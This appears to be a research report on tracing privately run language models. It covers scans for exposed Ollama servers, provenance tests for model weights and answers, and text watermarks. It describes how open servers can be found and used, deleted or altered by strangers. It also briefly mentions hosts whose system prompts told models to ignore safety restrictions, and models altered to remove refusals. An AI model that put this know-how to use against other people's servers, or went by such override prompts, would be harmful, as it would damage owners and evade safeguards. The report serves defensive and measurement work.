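The student who got a quantised model on a memory stick would appear only in the last two rows, and only if they chose to answer a survey or post on the forum.

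## Scanning the internet for running models

Download counts do not show where a model runs. For a small minority of machines, anyone can find out by sending them a request. These exposed hosts run model software that answers requests from the public internet. A scan can find the hobbyist's open home server, but not the student's offline laptop.

### How a scan recognises model software

A machine on the public internet has a numerical address and 65,535 numbered ports, which let different programs receive separate connections. Most programs for running models use a default port unless somebody changes it. A scanner tries that port at one address after another. If a program answers, its reply often identifies the software, and the scanner can then request details. For example, anyone who can connect to an Ollama server can get lists of its stored and running models, with the stored models'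 sizes and quantisation levels.

Companies such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys continually scan the whole internet and keep searchable indexes of the results. Researchers rarely run such scans themselves. Cisco's *Detecting exposed LLM servers* notes that such an index leaves out machines behind firewalls and networks that have opted out, and that it can fail to recognise software whose owner has moved it to another port or removed its name from its replies.

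The names in a model list don't reliably identify the models. The security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found 1,190 that listed gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of these models, so the entries were presumably small models that somebody had renamed. A researcher has to test a model's behaviour to identify it.

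### Whether Ollama is open by default

Published studies disagree about how machines running Ollama become exposed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* says that Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on until someone changes a setting. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about a security flaw in Ollama, both say that it is public by default.

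SentinelLABS is right about ordinary installations. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the program listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that a computer uses to connect to itself and that other machines cannot reach.

However, many people install Ollama with Docker, a tool that packages a program together with everything it needs. The standard command in Ollama's *Docker* instructions publishes Ollama's port, and Docker warns that a published port is open to the outside world unless the user restricts it. Wiz, a security company, also says that the standard Linux installation accepts only local connections, while the Docker version listens on every network connection. Cornelißen adds that a common Linux firewall doesn't help, because Docker routes traffic around it. Someone who runs the official command on a rented server with a public address can therefore expose Ollama to the internet without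 changing any settings. A home router usually blocks incoming connections unless its owner has set it to allow them.

The disagreement affects how well a scan represents Ollama's users. Exposed hosts are mostly machines whose owners changed a setting or used Docker on a public server, and these owners may differ from other users in many ways. If every installation were public by default, exposed hosts might be fairly typical.

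### 175,000 hosts in 293 days

In January 2026, SentinelLABS (the research arm of a security company) and Censys published the longest study of exposed hosts. Over 293 days, their scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were visible only briefly. About 36%, or 63,000, appeared in a single observation, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This group of about 23,000 hosts is a better measure of steady use than the total of 175,108. Among them, SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable machines that were reachable 87% of the time on average.

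The hosts ran much the same models everywhere. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit setting, appeared on 48% of hosts. Of the quantisations observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. This is some of the best direct evidence that people who host models themselves rely on quantised copies, although it comes only from people whose machines were exposed.

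About 48% of hosts reported that they could call tools, meaning that the model can write requests for another program to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found, because a stranger might use such a model to reach private files. The figure probably overstates the danger, because the scan did not show how many hosts had a program attached to carry out the requests. On at least 201 hosts, the model's standing instructions were a standard text that told it to ignore safety restrictions. The true number may be higher, since many hosts do not reveal their instructions.

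When SentinelLABS grouped hosts by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under a different grouping, large cloud companies and residential or telecom networks each had 32%. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% or 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Hosts on home and telecom networks stored more models on average but were less often running one, as one would expect of personal computers that people switch on when they need them.

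### 320,000 services, not all of them models

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA's index for 15 programs associated with language models, including Ollama, and found 320,102 services as of 20 April 2025. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of these.

The total is much larger than the number of machines running models. Only 172,476 services, or 54%, were in categories of software that runs or serves models. Another 118,569 were user interfaces, such as Open WebUI and NextChat, which may pass requests to a model on another machine or to a company like OpenAI, and 29,057 were general programming tools. One computer can also count twice, because people often install Open WebUI alongside Ollama.

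Hou and colleagues then sent requests without a password to a random sample of each program's services. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 responded to at least one request, and 289 responded to a request for their list of models. Only 2 of 381 Open WebUI services responded. If the samples were representative, about 133,000 of the services would have responded without a password, and 94% of those would have been Ollama services. Later studies therefore have good reason to concentrate on Ollama, but as a result they provide little information about people who use other programs.

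### Why counts run from 1,100 to 300,000

Cisco found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 that same month. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the security blog insecurestack, found more than 25,000 in April 2026, and Cyera reported about 300,000 in May. These figures don't measure the same thing, though they are often repeated as if they did.

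| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers found through Shodan's index, mainly on the default port | 1,139 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| Censys, likely decoys removed | September 2025 | Ollama on one day, on any port | About 10,600 |
| Censys, before removing decoys | September 2025 | Ollama hosts on one day, on any port | 21,100 |
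| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama hosts in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Ollama services in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | All Ollama hosts seen at any time | 175,108 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Ollama servers, with no counting method given | About 300,000 |

#### One day or many

A total that accumulates for months will be larger than a count for one day, even if the number of open machines never changes. SentinelLABS's figures show how large the difference can be:

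7,230,000 observations ÷ 293 days ≈ 24,700 observations a day

If the scans recorded each host at most once a day, an average of about 24,700 hosts were visible each day, close to the 21,100 that Censys found on one day in September. The totals of 175,108 and 21,100 may therefore describe much the same population.

Changing addresses inflate the cumulative total. Many home internet providers periodically change a customer's address, and a scanner that identifies machines by address will count the same machine again after each change. A home server whose address changed every week would be counted as 42 hosts in 293 days. SentinelLABS does not say how many of its short-lived hosts were machines it had already counted at other addresses. The number could be large, since more than half of all hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks.

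#### Hosts or services

Hou and colleagues counted services, and one machine can offer many. In an extreme case, they found 6,206 services under one domain name, all on two internet addresses. Censys counted hosts and left out entries listed by domain name. These differences may explain part of the gap between the 155,423 services in FOFA's index and the 21,100 hosts that Censys found five months later, but neither study gives enough detail to show how much.

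#### Where scanners look and what they accept as proof

Censys checks every port, and over 25% of the Ollama instances it found ran on non-default ports. Cisco's search focused on default ports, so it would have missed most of these.

A count also depends on whether a machine must answer a prompt to be included. Cisco sent a simple test prompt to each of the 1,139 servers it found, and only 214 replied with an answer from a model. Most of the others had no model loaded. Censys sent two questions to each model on the 10,600 instances it found, and about 1,500 instances replied. The machines that would generate text for a stranger were therefore about a fifth of those that identified themselves as Ollama in Cisco's scan, and about a seventh in Censys's.

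By contrast, 57% of the Ollama services sampled by Hou and colleagues responded to a request for text. The researchers may have counted responses without model-generated text, such as error messages.

#### Decoys

Security researchers set up decoy machines, called honeypots, to find out what attackers do. A decoy can identify itself as Ollama without running a model. Over half of the 21,100 hosts Censys counted were in a single Amazon network, and more than 70% of those appeared to offer 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, the next largest provider, no host had more than 26. A real server seldom offers so many services, so Censys removed every host with over 45, and the count fell by half.

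That rule is crude, since it would keep a decoy that imitates only one program. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that each imitated Ollama or one of two similar programs. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests were for model lists, version numbers and similar information. Many scanners are evidently taking inventory of decoys that other researchers set up.

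Hou and colleagues found 88,257 services hosted by Amazon, more than by any other company. They attribute clusters of near-identical services to people reusing ready-made installations, but decoys would produce similar clusters. Neither SentinelLABS nor Hou and colleagues mention removing decoys.

#### Whether exposure is growing

insecurestack compared its figure of 25,000 with Cisco's 1,139 and concluded that better indexing could not explain a 22-fold increase. The Censys count suggests that it could explain most of it, because Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco found 1,139. The two Shodan searches may also have differed. Cisco describes matching a port number and a keyword, while insecurestack relied on Shodan's own label for the software.

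Later figures don't show a consistent trend. Rapid7 found 7,675 servers in November 2026, fewer than Censys had found a year earlier, even after Censys removed likely decoys. But in October 2026, Censys reported that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes from the same report that exposed industrial control systems grew by only 4%. General improvements in Censys's scanning should have affected both figures similarly, so they probably don't explain the difference. Censys may still have become better at recognising AI software in particular.

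*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites another count, by the company Mysterium VPN, of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% of them required a login. Like the 63% figure, this count covers more than Ollama, so it doesn't show whether the number of open Ollama servers has risen or fallen.

The counts that come closest to a single day range from about 8,000 to 25,000 Ollama hosts. The true number is more likely to be in the lower half of that range because decoys inflate the counts. Cyera's figure of 300,000 can't be used to estimate how many hosts are open at one time unless Cyera publishes its method.

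### Why exposed hosts cannot be scaled up

It is tempting to use a scan to estimate how many people run models privately. The formula is simple:

all installations = exposed hosts ÷ fraction of installations that are exposed

Suppose a scan finds 10,000 genuine exposed hosts. The total number of installations would be 100,000 if one in ten is exposed, a million if one in a hundred is, and ten million if one in a thousand is. The scan doesn't measure the share of installations that are exposed, so an estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of a hundred even if the count of hosts is perfect.

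A survey could in principle estimate the fraction of installations that are exposed to the internet. But if only one in a thousand is exposed, a survey of 1,000 Ollama users would include one exposed machine on average, and many surveys of that size would include none. The researchers would also have to test each participant's machine, since people who exposed a server by mistake would not know to report it.

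Exposed hosts are also a poor guide to which models or machines are typical. Suppose there are a million laptops running models, of which 0.1% are exposed, and 20,000 rented servers, of which half are. A scan would find 1,000 laptops and 10,000 servers, so servers would make up 91% of the results but only 2% of the installations. The real fractions are unknown, but Docker's behaviour and the protection home routers give suggest that rented servers are much more likely to be exposed. SentinelLABS's finding that Q4_K_M is the most common format on every kind of network is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the mix of networks.

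### From an address to an operator

Public registers of internet addresses usually name the company that provides the connection, not its customer. For a rented server, that company is the cloud provider. For a hobbyist's home server, it is the internet provider, which may later give the same address to another customer but can look up who had it at a particular time. Researchers cannot normally see those records, though police may be able to demand them.

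Identifying the right customer may not identify the operator, since several people can share a connection. Censys found Ollama at some companies that set up technology for their customers, but could not tell how much control those customers had.

Cisco found a few customised models whose names alone identified the organisation hosting them, and withheld those names to protect the organisation's privacy. A domain name can also point to an owner, but more than 210,000 of the services Hou and colleagues found had no valid one.

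Location is also a weak clue. Virginia has 18% of the exposed hosts in the US, according to SentinelLABS, probably because it has so many data centres. Someone in another country can rent a server there. insecurestack points out that, from outside, a student's project on a rented German server looks the same as a regulated company's system for processing customer data. European cybersecurity and data protection rules treat the two very differently.

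SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous, meaning it could not classify those hosts by network type. This measure of anonymity is misleading because the provider of an unclassified network may know exactly who its customer is, and a host labeled "residential" could belong to any of millions of people.

In Rapid7's scan, the model lists on 4,209 of 7,675 servers (54.8%) contained signs that strangers had accessed the servers, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. A list of models on an open server is therefore poor evidence of what its owner chose to install. If someone uses such a server to write fraudulent emails, any record of the text's origin will show the owner's address.

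A server may list a model that does not run on it. Cornelißen reports that about 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it does not know how many of these servers could use the cloud models.

### Ethics and law of probing

Looking up a machine in an existing index is the least intrusive way to study it, because the researcher sends the machine nothing. Cisco chose the Shodan index partly for this reason, and mentions the legal and practical problems of scanning address ranges directly. But it then sent a prompt to each server it found, so using the index only avoided contact with machines that were irrelevant to the study.

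Asking an exposed host for its model list uses almost none of the owner's computing resources, but sending it a prompt uses the owner's processor and electricity, and the reply may reveal something private. When Censys asked models about their purpose, some answers showed that people had set them up for religious guidance or to help with mental health. Publishing the answers without the hosts' addresses reduces the harm, but the owners had not agreed to take part.

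Requests that change a server are even harder to defend. Ollama's interface lets a visitor use, delete or create models. insecurestack tested deletion only on its own machine. Hou and colleagues say the requests they sent to other people's servers were read-only and non-destructive, yet their results include response rates for deleting, copying and creating models. They do not explain how they tested these operations without risking a change.

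Countries differ on whether a missing password makes access lawful. Germany's main data espionage offence applies only if the intruder overcomes special security protecting the data, so reading an open server's model list probably would not qualify. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no such condition. A person can commit an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised, so the legal position depends largely on whether an open server implies permission. A researcher who requests a list that the software offers to every visitor has a better argument than one who runs prompts at the owner's expense.

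The best reason to scan is to warn the owners. An address seldom identifies the owner, so the warning usually has to go through the network provider. A cloud provider can contact its customer or disconnect the server. SentinelLABS notes that when a machine is on a home network or with a small hosting company, often nobody has both the means and the authority to act.

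## Identifying which model a file or service contains

A model's name is poor evidence of what it is, as the 1,190 open servers that listed gpt-4o and claude-3-opus show. A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but converting one of them changes its hash. Researchers have developed tests that can identify a model from its weights or answers, even after people have renamed, shrunk or retrained it. What these tests can establish depends on how "the same model" is defined.

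### When two files are the same model

Suppose four people start from the same open-weight model. The first quantises it to 4 bits, the second fine-tunes it on medical textbooks, and the third merges it with a different model by averaging the two sets of weights. The fourth asks the model a million questions and trains a new model on the replies, a technique called distillation.

The quantised copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, so most people would call it the same model. The fine-tuned copy was made from the same original but may answer medical questions quite differently. The merge combines the weights of two models. The distilled model may sound like the original, although none of its weights come from the original.

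Researchers usually ask whether one model descends from another rather than whether the two are the same, but they define descent differently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) treats two models as independent if they began from separate random weights. By that definition, the quantised copy, the fine-tuned copy and the merge are all related to the original, but the distilled model is not. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tests whether a model is independent of the original's training run. By that definition, the distilled model is related too, because it learned from text that the original produced.

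The better definition depends on the purpose. Someone looking for copied weights can ignore the distilled model, but someone who has found a dangerous flaw in the original has to check the distilled model too, because it may have learned the flaw from the original's answers.

### What each test needs

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. If there is no fingerprint, an investigator can use a heritage test, which checks the weights or the answers for signs that one model was derived from another. These tests start from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, so a very small p-value is evidence that the models are related.

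| Evidence | Access required | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fingerprint | The secret prompts, and a suspect model that answers questions | The suspect does not contain the fingerprint | Number of planned replies |
| Weights | The weights of both models | The models began from independent random weights | How well similar parts of the two models line up |
| Answers | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and several unrelated models | The suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with unrelated models | Share of prompts with the same next token |
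| Answers and training order | The suspect's probabilities for given texts, and the order in which the developer used its training data | The suspect is independent of the developer's training run | Correlation between those probabilities and the training order |

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model by training it to give unusual replies to a few secret prompts. For example, a prompt might be a string of random characters and its reply "marzipan". If the developer later suspects that a company's chatbot uses the model, they can send it the prompts and check for the planned replies. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving each planned reply, and the replies were independent, the chance of it giving three planned replies to three prompts would be one in a billion.

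The developer also has to show that it chose the replies in advance. Otherwise anyone who noticed a model's odd reply to an odd prompt could claim to have planted it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes chain-and-hash, a technique that makes such false claims harder by determining the replies separately for each model owner.

Planted fingerprints cannot help identify models already released without them, and a developer that reveals a secret prompt to prove its case can no longer rely on its secrecy. It is also unclear how many developers use fingerprints. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of fingerprints or other provenance techniques. Some developers may use fingerprints without saying so, since the method depends on secrecy.

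#### Marks unique to each recipient

A developer can also give every recipient a differently marked copy. *FedTracker* (2022) proposes this for organisations that train a model jointly and would otherwise receive identical copies. The method assigns each organisation a different list of +1s and −1s, then adjusts some weights in that organisation's copy so that the list can later be read back from them. If a copy leaks, the investigator reads its list and looks for the recipient whose list is most similar.

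Suppose the lists have 64 values and a leaked copy matches one customer's list in 60 places. A random list would match in about 32. The probability that it would match in 60 or more is about 4 in 100 trillion, so a coincidence is very unlikely even among 1,000 customers.

If the leaker posts the file unchanged, the developer can identify the copy from its hash alone, because each recipient's file has different bytes. The mark is useful if someone has converted the file, provided the mark survives the conversion. It shows whose copy leaked but not who posted it, which could be the customer, an employee or a thief. This method suits early access for a few customers, as in the Miqu case, better than a public release.

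### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own list of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of the units is random. Unit 5 in one model is therefore no more similar to unit 5 in an independently trained model than to any other unit in that model. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 5 still resembles the parent's unit 5.

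Zhu and colleagues base their test on this fact. For each layer, the software pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then uses Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the paired units come in the same order:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units. Suppose a layer has five units, and each unit in one model pairs with the unit of the same number in the other. Then r is 1, which would happen by chance between unrelated models 1 time in 120. If unit 1 pairs with unit 2 and unit 2 with unit 1, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units in each of its 32 layers, so even a correlation of 0.1 in one layer would be overwhelming evidence that two models are related. The test turns each layer's correlation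 into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers. If both models have the same architecture and their developers used ordinary training methods, each layer's p-value is exact, whatever the training data.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. To check for false matches, they trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They compared these models at four points in training using four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many tests of unrelated models.

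One of the four versions also works on models with different architectures. It pairs the units twice, using two different sets of measurements from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It could also show which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

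#### Finding out which model came first

Zhu and colleagues' test can show that two files are related, but it can't show whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third model.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) tries to rebuild the whole family tree of a set of models. It uses two measurements to find the most plausible tree, rather than testing a null hypothesis. One is the distance between two models' weights, which tends to grow with the number of rounds of training that separate them in the tree. The other is kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a model's weights contain. Kurtosis usually rises while a developer trains a general model and falls when someone fine-tunes that model for a narrower task.

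Suppose models A and B are 2 units apart, B and C are also 2 apart, and A and C are 4 apart. The shortest links connect A to B and B to C, so B is in the middle. If B and C are fine-tuned models, and kurtosis is 9 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, then A is the original, B came from A, and C came from B.

The researchers tested the method mainly on image models. In a collection of 105 models from five families, it got 94% of the links right, including their direction, when every descendant had all its weights fine-tuned. It got 96% to 100% right with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the weights. Overall accuracy fell to 83% when the collection mixed both kinds. The method also rebuilt the family tree of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one mistake, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 instead of beside it.

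These results are encouraging for the millions of models with poor documentation. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lack information about their heritage. But the method requires labels showing which models are general and which are specialised, and in the tests it was also given the number of families to look for. On a real model hub, much of that information would be missing.

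### Comparing answers

An investigator often cannot get a suspect model's weights, for example when the model runs behind a company's chatbot. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. The prompts avoid phrases with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to", because nearly all models would continue them the same way.

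Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 160 of 1,000 prompts, and unrelated models are known to agree with it on 100. A z-score expresses the difference in standard errors, which measure how much the count would vary by chance:

z = (0.160 − 0.100) ÷ √(0.100 × 0.900 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 6.3

The chance of a z-score this high between unrelated models is about one in eight billion. However, this calculation treats the 10% baseline as exact. Nikolić and colleagues measure the baseline on the same number of prompts, so it has a sampling error too. Using the average of the two rates, 0.130, gives:

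z = (0.160 − 0.100) ÷ √(2 × 0.130 × 0.870 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.0

This is still strong evidence, with a probability of about one in 30,000. The suspect must also agree with the possible parent significantly more than with each control. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.

In tests on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents. With more prompts, it found more parents, but a larger share of its matches were wrong because it began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models.

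The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of matches were correct on the more varied of the two model collections. Two medical models may agree because both get medical questions right, so using only general chatbots as controls would make them look related.

#### Why similar answers can mislead

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a false match between Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 1.4B Deduped, which the research group EleutherAI trained separately on two versions of the same dataset, one with duplicates removed. The two models gave the same next token on 79.8% of prompts, while a fine-tuned descendant of Pythia 1.4B agreed with it on only 77.1%. The test of Nikolić and colleagues would give a p-value of about 0.00001 on these results, even though the two models are independent. Both models had probably seen the text used for the prompts in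 training, which may have made them agree more than they would on random prompts. Collecting more answers would not have removed the error, because the two models are similar.

Zhu and colleagues found much the same with Llama models. CodeLlama's next-token predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than did those of the original LLaMA, which was trained separately. Their test of the models' weights classified both pairs correctly. An investigator who has the weights should therefore use them instead of relying on the model's answers.

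#### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by testing for traces of the order of the original model's training data. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model tends to memorize texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. A descendant inherits this pattern, but an independently trained model cannot have learned it, even from the same texts, because the original order was random.

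The test measures the correlation between the probability the suspect model assigns to each training text and the text's position in the training order. The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but with a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors above zero.

The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned descendants of the Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data is public. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The test also revealed a labelling error: Pythia 2.8B Deduped, a popular research model, matched the training order of the dataset with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰) and showed no significant match with the order implied by its documentation.

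This test requires the training order, which few developers publish. A developer could run it privately on a suspected copy, or disclose the order of one part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result. Ideally, the suspect service would report probabilities, though the researchers also obtained a p-value of 0.00016 by estimating them from one sampled token per prompt. They estimated that testing a commercial service would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

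#### Checking what a hosted service runs

A company that pays for a hosted model may want to check that the host runs the promised version. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method called model equality testing, in which the company sends the same requests to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the range of replies. This can detect a substitution without identifying the replacement.

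Other shortcuts are less reliable. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families from the number of tokens that a service counts in a prompt. The method made no mistakes on the models used to develop it. On new models, it gave a usable measurement for only half of the pairs, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those. Many models share the software that divides text into tokens, and a host may add hidden text of its own, so the count depends more on this set-up than on the weights. The study fixed its thresholds before looking at the new models. Otherwise, readers could easily have mistaken the perfect early result for proof that the method works.

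### What survives quantisation, training, merging and distillation

#### Quantised copies

Quantisation changes almost every stored number but seems to have little effect on weight-based tests. When Horwitz and colleagues quantised half the models in a collection, the accuracy of their family trees fell by less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues found an extremely strong match between Llama 2 70B and a version of Miqu, whose weights had leaked only in quantised form. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that similarity was also fairly high after quantisation with GPTQ when measured by comparing the numbers inside two running models.

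*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its planted fingerprints also survived quantisation. Tests based on answers should work well at 8 bits, when a model's answers hardly change, and become less reliable as quality falls. A 2-bit copy that can no longer solve simple problems may no longer give the same answers as its parent, though its weights could still show where it came from.

#### Fine-tuned copies

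Fine-tuning is a harder test because owners can change a model as much as their budget allows. Zhu and colleagues still recognised Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2. Llemma was built on CodeLlama, which was itself fine-tuned from Llama 2, and the two rounds of extra training used 750 billion tokens in total, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), three descendants of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 on a measure of shared weights. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture all scored within 0.00005 of zero, so even the lowest descendant's score was thousands of times larger.

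Results for planted fingerprints are less uniform. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that most of its models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two common datasets. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test was weakest on small models. For three of the descendants it missed, the changes that hid their connection to the original model also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

A fingerprint can also depend on a feature that people deliberately change. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that recognises models by the internal pattern that makes them refuse harmful requests. The method still worked after quantisation, ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but was vulnerable to attacks on a model's safety training. It may therefore be least reliable for models altered to remove refusals, such as the thousands that 10a Labs counted, even though these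 are among the models investigators most want to trace.

#### Merged models

If somebody merges two models by averaging, each weight in the result lies between the corresponding weights of the parents. Suppose one weight is 0.20 in parent A, 0.60 in parent B and 0.30 in the merge. The merge appears to be 75% A and 25% B, since 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. One weight is not enough to show this, because any number between 0.20 and 0.60 corresponds to some mixture. But if thousands of other weights give the same proportions, coincidence is no longer plausible.

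*modelDNA* (2026) uses this principle to estimate how much each parent contributed, and checks its estimates against merges with published recipes. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, a few per cent of the full file at 16 bits. The method needs the right parents in its collection. If one of them is private, the best-fitting mixture may include the wrong models.

#### Distilled models

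Weight comparisons will normally miss distillation, since the new model starts from its own random weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists distillation among their typical weaknesses. Similar answers from the two models could suggest distillation, but they could also come from similar training data. An investigator will often be unable to tell which without other evidence, such as account records showing a million questions sent to the original.

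### Why a small error rate matters at scale

Suppose a developer compares its model with two million others, and the test wrongly reports a match for 0.1% of unrelated models:

2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 false matches

If the collection contains 500 real descendants and the test finds 90% of them, it reports 450 correct matches and about 2,000 false ones. Only 18% of the matches are correct, even though the test correctly rejects about 99.9% of unrelated models. Mapping a whole hub of two million models would involve about two trillion pairs and, at the same error rate, produce about two billion false matches.

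*modelDNA* reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so these quantities are realistic. It treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a match may lead a company to take legal action or to discard and retrain a model.

A stricter threshold solves much of the problem of false matches for tests with exact p-values. At a threshold of one in 100 million, comparing one model with two million others should produce 0.02 false matches on average. A threshold cannot do the same for tests that compare models' answers, because their worst errors come from real similarities between unrelated models. Someone searching a large collection could therefore make a shortlist with a test that takes little compute, then compare the weights of the shortlisted models and base any accusation on that comparison.

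### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list several unsolved problems with heritage tests: scaling them to a whole model hub, handling merged models, measuring how much each parent contributed, comparing models with different architectures, and recognising models whose makers try to hide their origin. They also note that no standard benchmark measures how well planted marks survive realistic combinations of changes, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning.

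*modelDNA* has made progress on identifying merged models and on reducing the resources needed to compare many models. Deliberate concealment looks harder to overcome. Zhu and colleagues simulated someone trying to disguise a copy, and one version of their test still recognised it, but nobody can test every possible disguise. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's maker does not know how their test works. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test based on models' answers, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect service to evade it. A clear match is therefore much more informative than a failure to find one, particularly when the maker has a reason to hide the model's origin.

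All these methods also need a model file or a service that responds to queries. If police seize the student's laptop, they can probably establish which published model the quantised file came from. A developer can query the hobbyist's open server to check whether it runs a descendant of the developer's model. But a fingerprint does not send out a signal, so no test of this kind can reveal that the student's copy exists while the laptop stays offline and in private hands.

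## Tracing use through generated text and reported incidents

Text that a model writes on an offline laptop may still reach other people. Someone who receives a fraudulent email could learn which model wrote it if the text carried a recognisable mark. Without a mark, investigators have to rely on operators' mistakes, seized computers and posts on criminal forums.

### How a secret list of words marks a text

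A text watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that a detector can find. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a design that many later methods build on. Before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens on it somewhat more likely. The list keeps changing, so no particular word stands out to a reader. A detector with the key can rebuild each list and count how many tokens came from their green lists.

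Suppose the software doubles the probability of every listed token, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the listed tokens had a combined probability of 50%, they rise to about 67%. But if the model gives a 99% probability to a token that is not on the list, the listed tokens rise only from 1% to about 2%. Predictable text, such as computer code, therefore carries a weaker mark.

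The detector's null hypothesis is that the text has no mark. If each list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of N tokens should contain about γN listed tokens, with a standard deviation of √(N × γ × (1 − γ)). For a text with S listed tokens, *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the z-score as:

z = (S − γN) ÷ √(N × γ × (1 − γ))

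If half the vocabulary is on each list and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 listed ones:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2

On a normal curve, an unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. Treating the tokens as 200 coin tosses gives about once in 75,000. The coin-toss figure is not exact either if every list has the same fixed size, because the tokens' chances of being listed are then slightly linked, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out. A score this high is still strong evidence about a single suspicious text, but a company that checked a million unmarked texts against this threshold should expect about a dozen false alarms.

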